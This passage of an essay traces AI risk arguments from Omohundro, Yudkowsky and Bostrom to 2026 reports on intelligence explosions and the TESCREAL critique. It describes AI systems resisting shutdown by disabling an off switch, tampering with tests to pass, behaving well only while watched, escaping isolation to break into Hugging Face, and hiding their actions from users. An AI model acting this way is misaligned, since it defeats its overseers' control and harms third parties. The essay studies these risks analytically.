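- It can get away with it. If people would catch it tampering with the switch 60% of the time and scrap it, disabling the switch would yield only 35 expected wins, and it would do better to play chess. This is Hanson's deterrence argument from 1996 in numbers.

Designers might try to make the robot indifferent to the switch by counting a shutdown as worth 100 wins. Just playing chess then scores 100 and disabling the switch scores 98.2, so the robot leaves the switch alone if those are its only choices. But it can also take over the computers, which scores 115. Taking them over and disabling the switch scores 125.2, so the robot does both. If the designers raise the value of a shutdown to 150, the robot does best by switching itself off at once. The value has to match the score the robot expects from carrying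 on, which keeps changing as the robot improves.

Omohundro argued that an AI should maximise expected utility because anything else is wasteful. An agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each exchange until it has the fruit it started with but less money. A machine that could redesign itself would notice such losses and remove the cause. The argument rests on a theorem by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

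The weak point in Omohundro's argument is the word "some". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that a machine that always does what its owner says could be perfectly consistent, with a utility function that counts obedient actions. A machine seeks resources because it has goals for how the world turns out that more resources keep helping it achieve, not because it is consistent. Omohundro's argument holds for machines with goals of that kind, so it matters a great deal whether people will build them. Many people would like to, because a machine that pursues results is useful to a company or an army.

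### Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk, 2008

In the same year Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky's chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, is largely about the mistakes people make when they predict what an AI will do. One of them, which he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, is to argue that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could build them. This leaves out any reason the superintelligence would want to build them. People make the same mistake when they say that AI will cure disease, or that it will kill us, because it will be able to.

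Yudkowsky therefore needed a motive for the AI in his own prediction, and he used the one Bostrom had described to the Extropians in March 1999. He wrote that the AI neither loves nor hates you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

Yudkowsky took an example of a badly chosen goal from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had suggested training machines to recognise human happiness from smiles and voices, and to want more of it. Yudkowsky thought such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard objected that it was inconsistent to imagine a machine clever enough to do this but too stupid to tell a person from a picture. This reply is still common, and Yampolskiy (2021) includes it in the taxonomy of objections in *AI Risk Skepticism*. The objection would work if the machine were trying to do what Hibbard meant. But a machine could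 see the difference and still prefer the pictures, if its training had taught it to value them.

The chapter also compares self-improvement with the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to 0.9994 more, one improvement sets off a chain of about 1,700 before the process stops. If the figure is 1.0006, the chain can continue without limit. A tiny change in the AI could therefore have a huge effect, and researchers who had watched it stall for years might get no warning. The comparison shows that a threshold can be very sharp, but it provides no evidence that AI will cross one. As in Good's argument, that depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last.

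Yudkowsky sorted remedies by whether they need everyone to cooperate, a majority, or just one capable group. He thought plans requiring unanimity were hopeless, which rules out relinquishment as Joy described it if a single holdout can build the machine. At the time he put his hopes in one group building a Friendly AI. The treaty he now proposes would need enough powerful countries to force the rest to comply.

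### Bostrom's two theses, 2012 and 2014

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom separated two claims that earlier writers had usually treated as one. He used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals.

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't have a goal it couldn't represent, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His main reason for the thesis was that being good at finding ways to achieve goals doesn't give a mind any final goals. He added that people evolved in groups, which may be why they resent cheats and care about their reputations. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes his conclusion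 that an artificial mind need not care about such things for their own sake, "not even to the slightest degree".

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom named five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He drew heavily on Omohundro but made a more cautious claim. He allowed that an agent might sacrifice itself if that served its goal, or even change its goals, for example to become a more trustworthy partner.

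Neither thesis alone is very worrying. A machine that could have any goal could have a kind one, and a kind machine with plenty of resources could be wonderful. Together, the theses weaken the hope that intelligent minds will come to share the same morals, because they suggest that such minds will tend to agree about means but needn't agree about ends. They still don't show that anyone will build a machine with a bad goal.

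In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom tried to complete the case. He added the possibility, which he had put to Hanson in 1996, that the first superintelligence would be too far ahead for anyone to stop. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak because that serves its real goal, then stops behaving well once it is strong. If that can happen, an AI's good behavior is poor evidence that it has the docility Good required.

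According to a discussion of the book by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom thought an advanced AI could fail in three especially bad ways. In "perverse instantiation", it achieves its goal by a method its makers would hate, as when a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces. In "infrastructure profusion", it uses up everything within reach in pursuit of its goal. In "mind crime", it creates conscious minds inside its own simulations and mistreats or deletes them, possibly without anyone outside knowing they exist.

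An obvious objection is that people could give the machine a modest goal. Bostrom answered it by considering an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. After making them, the AI can't be certain that it has counted correctly. If nothing else matters to it, it will use any amount of matter to halve even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a miscount, so it keeps building better machines for counting. Its designers might tell it to be satisfied with 99% certainty. It could then stop early, but a plan that consumes the Earth also reaches 99%, and the instruction gives it no reason to avoid that plan. Penalizing the machine for the resources it uses would be a better fix, provided that its designers could list everything they didn't want it to use.

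### Whether the theses show a danger

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses AI risk writers of defending a weak claim and then using a strong one. Bostrom gave good reasons to think that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible, but how much we should worry depends on how likely one is, and we can infer almost nothing about that from its being possible. Yampolskiy lists a related objection, that nobody will pick an AI at random from all possible minds, because people will build it for a purpose and throw away versions they dislike.

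The orthogonality thesis was only meant to counter the reassuring idea that intelligence brings good values. If it doesn't, designers have to supply those values, and Bostrom argued in 2014 that this would be hard. He thought it much easier to build a machine with a simple, measurable goal than one with the goal of human flourishing. That was an argument about engineering, and its conclusion doesn't follow from the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. People who cite the two theses as proof that AI will probably kill everyone deserve criticism.

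Yampolskiy also records the objection that a machine wouldn't try to preserve itself unless somebody programmed it to. This is true of machines that don't plan ahead towards a goal in the world, such as an ordinary chess program, but the chess robot shows why it is wrong for machines that do.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, attack the argument at a different point. They reduce it to two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control. According to Cannon's summary in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, these premises together are supposed to show that a superintelligence might have a goal at odds with human existence.

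Müller and Cannon say that the conclusion doesn't follow because the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. To escape human control, a machine would need *general* intelligence, the full range of abilities that people have, including the ability to think about which goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which finds the means to goals it already has. Using the same sense in both premises would make one of them false. The orthogonality thesis fails for general intelligence, because a generally intelligent machine could reconsider a stupid goal, and a machine with only instrumental intelligence would lack something it needs to escape human control.

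Their objection is serious, because people do slide between the two senses. "Smarter than us at everything" suggests wisdom as well as cunning, and a wise machine would presumably see no point in making endless paperclips. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell relied on much the same idea in 2024. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes her as saying she didn't believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to our values.

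One reply accepts that the machine would have general intelligence but denies that this would change its goals, because a mind can understand a value without being moved by it. A machine built to make paperclips could consider whether they are worth making, but it would need a standard to judge by, and if its only standard is the number of paperclips, it will conclude that they are. Müller and Cannon could answer that a mind with such a rigid standard isn't really reflecting. They may be right about the word, but the machine would still be just as powerful.

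The other reply uses the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout. A machine that can predict, plan, invent, persuade and write software far better than people seems able to escape their control whether or not it ever considers which goals are worth having. To outwit us, it would have to reason a good deal about goals, including ours, and about which of its subgoals to drop, but it wouldn't have to question its final goal. To rebut this reply, Müller and Cannon need to show that questioning final goals is necessary for some ability that matters in a struggle for control, such as doing original science or understanding people well enough to deceive them. This is possible, since these abilities occur together in humans, but chess programs surpassed every human player without acquiring a grandmaster's other mental abilities.

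Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and deny only that superintelligence would be the cause. The machine in Bostrom's 2002 paragraph also pursues a badly chosen goal with great skill, so the remaining disagreement is about how skilled a machine could become before it had to understand why its goal was bad, and whether that understanding would make it stop.

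## What later AI risk writing kept, changed and dropped

In September 2026, 22 researchers urged governments to prepare for an "intelligence explosion", the term Good had introduced in 1965. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to develop modern neural networks, and senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time. People who expect the same future can therefore disagree about whether it includes an intelligence explosion. Good's standard, progress far faster than any science had ever seen, was closer to the first definition.

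Other early arguments have also survived with changes. The second column lists the earliest clear statement of each in the surviving records, though novelists had some of these ideas earlier.

| Argument | First clear statement found | Later version | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive self-improvement | Good, 1959: people set a good machine to design a better one | Chan and colleagues, 2026: a company runs the equivalent of millions of AI researchers, which help to build their successors | A whole research operation improves, not one machine, and economists now try to test whether the process would explode |
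| One leader or many | Hanson and Bostrom, 1996: a malicious AI could destroy everyone if it were far ahead of the rest | Bostrom, 2014: the first superintelligence may be too far ahead for anyone to stop | The leader may also be a company or government that uses AI |
| Arbitrary values | Wiener, 1960: a machine can win by its rules and sacrifice everything its owners care about | Bostrom, 2012: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal | A warning about bad instructions became a claim about possible minds in general |
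| Resource use | Moravec, 1992: competition drives minds to turn matter into computers | Omohundro, 2008, and Bostrom, 2012: more resources help with almost any goal | The argument no longer needs competitors |
| Hidden intentions | Bostrom, 1996: a malicious AI might seem "perfectly decent" | Bostrom, 2014: an AI behaves well while it is weak because that serves its real goal | The AI no longer has to be malicious |
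| Confinement | Vinge, 1993: a much faster mind would get out by giving "helpful advice" | Chan and colleagues, 2026: companies should do AI research on isolated networks | People propose to confine a company's research, as one precaution among several |

Most of these changes removed an assumption that the AI would be selfish or malicious, or would have rivals. This makes the arguments harder to dismiss, because critics can't answer them by saying that machines have no evolved lust for power. But with fewer assumptions about the AI, they also give less basis for predicting what it will do, so the later versions depend more on evidence about the systems people actually build.

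### What fell away

Moral convergence was the first reassuring idea that later AI risk writers dropped. Yudkowsky gave it up in stages after 1998, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gave other writers a short argument for doing the same. It now appears mainly as an objection to AI risk arguments, raised by critics such as Mitchell.

In early scenarios, such as those Clemmensen and Bostrom described in 1996, a superintelligence relied mostly on nanotechnology to act on the physical world. Swoboda and colleagues describe one that might get its way by trading on financial markets, impersonating people, swaying public opinion and breaking into power grids and military networks. This is easier to believe because all of these targets already exist, but it would also take longer. A machine that depends on power stations and chip factories can't safely kill the people who run them until it has replacements,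 and without nanotechnology it might need years to build those. Forste's 1996 argument that people would be useful to a superintelligence is therefore stronger now than when Clemmensen dismissed it.

Many Extropians hoped that some people would become superintelligent before any machine did, by having their brains copied into computers. The plan faded because nobody can copy a human brain, while AI systems already do a good deal of skilled work, and not because anyone refuted it. The loss matters because this route would have started with minds that already cared about people.

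Aliens were once the standard example of a powerful mind that nobody on Earth had designed. Researchers can now experiment on an unfamiliar mind instead of imagining one, by giving an AI system the same task a thousand times and changing one detail. The comparison with aliens still fits in one respect, because developers didn't choose how these systems work inside. But a system that has learned from human writing starts out much closer to us than an alien mind would.

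### From programmed goals to trained ones

Early writers mostly imagined programmers typing in the AI's goal. I. J. Good was closer to what happened, because he expected people to train a neural network partly by reward and punishment.

Today's developers start with a network that has billions of adjustable numbers. They give it enormous amounts of human writing and repeatedly adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Then they have it answer questions or carry out tasks, score the results, and adjust the numbers again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Vinge's guess that researchers might reach superhuman AI while "just tweaking some parameters" describes this process quite well. Developers never enter a final goal, and nobody can reliably find one by looking at the numbers. Swoboda and colleagues warn that the tools for explaining a network's inner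 workings can give plausible but misleading answers.

In the older stories, the machine takes its instructions too literally. Writers usually compare it to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Language models usually understand what people mean by a request, so critics are partly right to call these stories naive. But training still rewards whatever scores well, even if nobody intended it.

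An invented example shows how this could teach a system to cheat. Suppose it can honestly solve 80 programming tasks out of 100. On the other 20, it can either admit failure, which scores nothing, or alter the test so that its program appears to work. Cheating scores 1 point if nobody notices and loses 3 if somebody does. If the graders catch a fraction p of the cheating, each attempt scores on average

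(1 − p) × 1 − p × 3 = 1 − 4p

so training encourages cheating whenever the graders catch less than a quarter of it. Catching more would help. But if they catch all the clumsy tampering and none of the subtle kind, training will discourage the clumsy kind and reward the subtle kind. The result could look very like the machine Bostrom warned about, which behaves well only when people can see it, even though nobody gave it a secret plan and it may not have one.

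### Misuse, gradual loss of control and policy

Recent writers describe two routes from AI to human extinction, according to Swoboda and colleagues. An AI could pursue goals that conflict with ours, or people could misuse AI or have accidents with it, especially in making biological or chemical weapons. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known.

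Bostrom mentioned bad groups in 1996, and in 2000 Joy feared what small groups could do with dangerous knowledge, but misuse has since become a central part of AI risk writing. The docility that I. J. Good hoped for doesn't prevent it, because a perfectly docile machine will help a murderer as readily as anyone else. A machine that can refuse bad orders is safer in that respect, but its own values then matter again because they affect which orders it refuses.

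Good's 1970 story about the off switch and the passage Joy quoted from Kaczynski both already describe a gradual loss of control. AI research now provides a concrete case. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI* (2026) reports a warning from Chan and colleagues that as people withdraw from the research, they may lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. Each step can be sensible by itself, so people may never think to use the off switch.

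Cade and Vinge thought competition would defeat any attempt at restraint, so they had little to propose. Chan and colleagues propose many measures, including independent auditors inside the leading companies, compulsory reports on how much of the research AI does, and possibly a limit on how fast capabilities grow. They also want states to clarify how deterrence would apply during an intelligence explosion, so that nobody starts a war by mistake. Hanson relied on deterrence too, in 1996, but he wanted to deter the AIs rather than governments.

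Some of the proposals respond directly to the old pessimism. For example, the paper recommends developing tools to verify international limits before anyone needs them. The proposals also carry risks. According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), the paper warns that badly designed rules could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. Politics may also get in the way. InfoCom notes that President Trump told the United Nations that America would reject any globalist scheme for controlling AI.

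### Whether AI is speeding up its own improvement

Machines now help design better machines, as Good said they would. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) gives figures from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

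These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast the research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The figure for code is an even poorer guide to speed, since writing code may not have been what limited it.

More usefully, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether each improvement in AI helps research enough to keep progress accelerating without more researchers or chips. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They roughly estimate that making AI algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points. If each point made AI research 15% more productive, that gain would make research about 1% more productive, just enough for the next 1% improvement to arrive as quickly as the last one. With a bigger productivity gain per point, progress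 would accelerate by itself, and with a smaller one it would slow down unless people kept adding researchers and chips.

They estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The company's models had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, well below the 15% required. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain smaller still. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over the whole period may understate its current value.

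The 15% depends on how much progress researchers get from extra effort. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that 1% more effort, sustained over time, yields 1% more efficiency. Chan and colleagues used estimates of about 1.2% to 1.9% from past research, according to Dong Jing's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. If the two papers are measuring the same thing, as they seem to be, the gain required per point falls to between 8% and 13%, which includes 9%, so the difference between the papers is smaller than it appears. The highest figure in a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, was a twofold gain in productivity. That would give only about 4% per point, which is too low on any of these assumptions.

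Exame reports that Chan and colleagues also estimated that if AI did all the research and nothing got in the way, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half, so that a year's progress would take about five weeks. They don't think the explosion has begun, but they think the newest systems are probably near the turning point. They list several things that could slow progress, including shortages of data and computing power, and the three months or more that it takes to train a large model. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo* adds that they describe their evidence as preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect.

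Acceleration could also stop because AI may be much better at improving some parts of the process than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already uses a chip at 50% of its possible efficiency. However clever the AI is, it can only double that. They therefore think temporary growth spurts are likely, followed by slower progress while the parts that AI can't improve catch up. Some algorithms may also work well only with far more computing power, in which case better ideas couldn't be put to good use until more chips were available.

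*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the most important newer evidence, a METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR found that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is better evidence than a company's claims about itself, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for predicting what comes next.

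A doubling also doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. The test holds the numbers of researchers and chips constant, and AI companies have been adding both rapidly. Small errors also compound, so two reasonable readings of the same data can give dates for full automation that are years apart. After the METR report, Paul Christiano, who had been more hopeful than Soares in 2023, called for a pause and said that AIs could potentially take over within six to twelve months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thought some people were overreacting, and put the chance of AI that could fully automate its own research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

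*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. The companies' researchers may know something that the academics don't, or working there may make people optimistic about their own products. It is hard to tell which, because the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out.

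Thousands of people at the leading companies direct many copies of AI systems, and each new generation takes months to train. So far, this doesn't look much like Yudkowsky's seed AI, a single program that rewrites itself, and it fits Hanson's expectation that progress would come from many small advances. But copies owned by one company could eventually do what Hanson thought only a large community of researchers could do.

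### What AI systems have done without permission

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on computer security problems. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them reached the internet without authorisation, and hundreds took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

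Choi (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet safety standards. The model had reportedly failed to tell users what it had done, and had continued tasks and used outside services without permission. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also acknowledged that their models got out of control in tests, according to InfoCom.

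These incidents support several early warnings. Confinement failed even though the agents did not think a million times faster than the people confining them. The agents also used other people's computers to carry out an assigned task, much as Omohundro said his chess robot would. And when a model leaves out what it has done, its behaviour is harder to judge from its own account, which was the weakness in Good's hope that a machine would tell us how to control it.

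None of this is evidence of malice, since the agents broke into Hugging Face while doing a task that people had given them. Ordinary training can explain the behaviour, because it rewards systems for finishing tasks and doesn't always penalise how they do it. In *AI #178*, Mowshowitz rejects OpenAI's presentation of the attack as largely a problem of weak barriers, and argues that the training itself produces systems that will do almost anything to complete a task. Stronger barriers and better training would both help, but stronger barriers alone would leave that tendency in place.

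The incidents don't show that the systems have a fixed goal, either. Bostrom's paperclip maker pursues the same goal whatever anyone asks it to do. For evidence of such a goal, researchers would need to see a system pursue one aim across unrelated tasks, especially when doing so lowered its score and it had reason to think nobody was watching. An agent that cheats on a security test may be doing whatever the current task seems to reward, and may pursue a different goal in the next one. It could still do great damage as a side effect, as Clemmensen warned.

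The incidents also don't show how common such behaviour is. Companies look for it, often in tests designed to provoke it, and then decide what to publish. The rate also depends on the number of tasks, since a hundred incidents could come from a thousand tasks or a billion.

Hanson's 1996 prediction that AIs would police one another is also coming true in a practical way. InfoCom reports that the independent investigators had to use AI to analyse the attack because its records were so extensive. Dawn Song of Berkeley and Meta, who signed the September paper, said that people can no longer monitor agents adequately without AI. Bostrom objected to Hanson in 1996 that later AIs might inherit the faults of the first. His objection applies here if the same company trains the monitoring AIs and the AIs they monitor by the same methods.

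### The case made by current critics

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three arguments that critics commonly make in the press and find all three insufficient. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation, bias and loss of privacy. They answer that the success of ChatGPT explains the surge of investment in AI better than fear of extinction does, and that politicians have continued to pass laws about present harms. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. This is decent evidence that any distraction has been limited, but there may still have been some. In any case, the argument is about what people should work on first, and the risk could be real even if it gets too much attention.

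Other critics say that human failings are the real danger, because people believe the hype, give careless instructions or use AI to hurt one another. If so, we can prevent disasters by correcting those failings, without studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every bad decision counts as a human failing, including carelessly delegating research to an AI, the claim is true of any technology and therefore uninformative. They also argue that we may need to study extreme cases to learn which failings matter.

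That reply is fair, but the critics have a good point about the incidents of 2026. People chose the rewards, ran the tests and relied on isolation that didn't work. Better security and more careful training would probably have prevented much of the trouble, whatever anyone believes about superintelligence.

The strongest of the three arguments is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous system, because they can decline to build it, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. In 2023 Blake Richards and three colleagues added that a superintelligence would need us to supply its electricity and chips, so it would try to preserve us, as we would preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could get resources without our help, copy itself, and make itself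 too damaging to switch off.

That answer relies too heavily on the definition of superintelligence. The definition covers what a superintelligence could do once it existed, but the critics are mostly talking about the period before that. Systems of intermediate ability might give themselves away by failing at something they weren't yet good enough to do. Richards's comparison is weaker, because we preserve plants only as long as we have no better source of oxygen. By that comparison, people would be safe only as long as the economy needed them, though that could be a long time.

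Swoboda and colleagues were pessimistic about the chances of stopping before anyone builds a superintelligence, because no leading company had joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. The record since then is more mixed. OpenAI suspended some of its training in August 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, and suspended training of its most advanced models again in September after finding more problems. So a company can notice a danger and stop, even to its own disadvantage. But OpenAI stopped after its agents had broken into somebody else's computers, and it could stop only because the agents had done nothing irreversible.

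Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements by using AI models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The two sides disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, and much less about values or present facts. Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample, and the data presumably leave out people who think the subject isn't worth discussing. But the finding fits the older debate between Hanson and Bostrom, which centred on how far ahead the first superintelligence would be.

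The AI researcher Yann LeCun took Hanson's side of that question on the podcast. He expects that discoveries will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks other AIs' attempts to manipulate them, as a filter blocks spam. Chan and colleagues fear instead that an intelligence explosion would turn modest leads into decisive ones. As in 1996, the answer depends largely on speed. If progress becomes ten times faster, a six-month lead will represent as much progress as a five-year lead does today.

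## The dispute over the transhumanist origins of AI risk thinking

Critics and defenders of AI risk research also disagree about its origins, which measurements of AI progress can't settle. Many AI risk arguments circulated on a mailing list of transhumanists, and some critics think the research still reflects their ideology.

The best-known version of this claim comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they asked why so many organisations want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost any intellectual task. They traced this goal to seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL.

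| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome their biological limits |
| Extropianism | The libertarian form of transhumanism that More and his colleagues organised |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon cause an abrupt break in history |
| Cosmism | Our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to AI |
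| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Shaping the far future matters more than almost anything happening today |

Torres explained in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym began as a way to save space, because Bostrom by himself had ties to nearly all of these movements and lists of them kept interrupting the draft.

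### From eugenics to AGI

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper. Its historical argument goes roughly like this:

1. Francis Galton and his followers tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children.
2. Some twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, which aims to go beyond humanity instead of merely improving it.
3. The Extropians organised the modern movement in the late 1980s, and its members and ideas spread into the others.
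4. People in these movements founded, funded or inspired much of the work on AGI.
5. The eugenicists' prejudices survive among them, and the systems they build harm the same groups of people.

The second step has good support. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. But Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* contrasts the Extropians with H. G. Wells, who had promoted a world government with a ministry of eugenics. The Extropians thought people should avoid paying taxes, and they regarded the American drug regulator as their greatest enemy. Torres replies that voluntary eugenics would restrict freedom in practice. That may be so, but a movement that opposed state coercion did not inherit forced sterilisation, which was among the worst things eugenicists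 did.

AI risk thinking could still inherit the habit of ranking people from transhumanism. Globaia, which published a digest of the paper, lists the evidence for this. In 1996, leading figures on the Extropians list ranked races by intelligence, while other members worried that the press would call transhumanists racists or neo-eugenicists. The Centre for Effective Altruism later tested a way of scoring people partly by IQ. According to a former member, a candidate with an average IQ of 100 lost points.

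Bostrom also sent an email in the mid-1990s claiming that black people are less intelligent than white people and using a racial slur, according to Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*. He has since apologised. His 2002 paper on existential risks includes "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children until civilisation suffers. He added that IQ scores had in fact been rising, and that other developments would make the issue irrelevant long before evolution had much effect. Critics can fairly point out that one of those developments was genetic engineering to make children cleverer.

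These examples show that some influential people held such views. They don't show how common the views were, because Torres was looking for "some of the more egregious and shocking instances". The list had about 2,000 authors, and a search for the worst posts would find some whether few or many authors held such views.

The fifth step is weaker. An AI system usually picks up prejudice from its training data, so a company with no transhumanists would get much the same result from the same data. Gebru and Torres have a better explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's prejudice. A company that wants one system to do everything collects so much data that nobody can document or understand it properly, and the resulting failures mostly harm marginalised groups.

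Their engineering argument doesn't depend on the history either. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, they say nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. Engineers can test an X-ray-reading program on thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses, but they can't list the tests for a machine that is supposed to do anything. Yudkowsky also thinks nobody knows how to build such a machine safely. He and Gebru disagree much more about what would go wrong than about whether companies should be building it.

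### Earlier critics

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric, attacked transhumanist writing about AI on his blog years before anyone used the acronym. In the comments on Carrico's *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a reader called "Utilitarian" restated the criticisms in ten points and answered them. As this reader understood him, Carrico thought that believers in the Singularity resembled a religious cult, that transhumanists ignored politics, and that they gave existential risk too much weight compared with immediate problems. Utilitarian granted some similarities to religion but said that people would still have to examine the claims themselves.

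Another commenter, "jimf", replied that "truly impartial analysis" was not happening inside the movement. He recalled that in 2004 a member of the SL4 list had reproached himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI. He said nobody on the list had seemed to find this outrageous. Utilitarian agreed that an amateur had almost no chance of doing it, and wanted smarter people from outside to look at the problem. Jimf suspected that "the really smart people simply have better things to do."

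That was a reasonable guess in 2007, but Hinton and Bengio have since taken up the subject. His complaint about how the movement judged its own claims holds up better, since people who join a group because they already expect superintelligence are poor judges of whether it is coming.

*From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, a 2021 chapter by the political theorist Apolline Taillandier, describes how the transhumanist movement shifted from the Extropians' promise of limitless growth to a later concern with preventing catastrophe. Yudkowsky's own change of mind fits this shift, so it is too simple to say that AI risk thinking was inherited from transhumanism.

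Gebru and Torres can answer that hope and fear belong together, as heaven and hell do in a religion. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on their work, adds that fear of an apocalypse drives these people to build AGI before anyone else. This explanation fits Yudkowsky in 2000 very well, but it doesn't fit his present proposal to bomb data centres.

### People, money and arguments

The links between the lists and later institutions are easy to document. Bostrom says in *Apology for an Old Email* that he occasionally posted to the Extropians list as a student in London. He later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Sandberg, who had taken part in the same 1996 thread, worked for many years. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute and then, in 2009, the website LessWrong, where the Rationalist community formed.

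Bostrom's description of the list as a noisy place for conversations about all sorts of things is probably accurate, but it understates the importance of his own posts. His 1996 arguments about an unstoppable leader and a malicious AI that seems decent both reappear in *Superintelligence*. Because he wrote both the posts and the book, the evidence of a connection is strong. The evidence is weaker for Clemmensen's argument that an AI might kill people as a side effect. Bostrom replied to others in the thread where Clemmensen made this argument and had probably read Clemmensen's posts, but he could have thought of his 2002 example independently.

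Some of the funding came through the same connections. Peter Thiel, an investor, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became major funders of the Rationalists' work. In 2012 Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astrophysicist Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price, according to a chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). The Future of Life Institute followed in 2014, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial.

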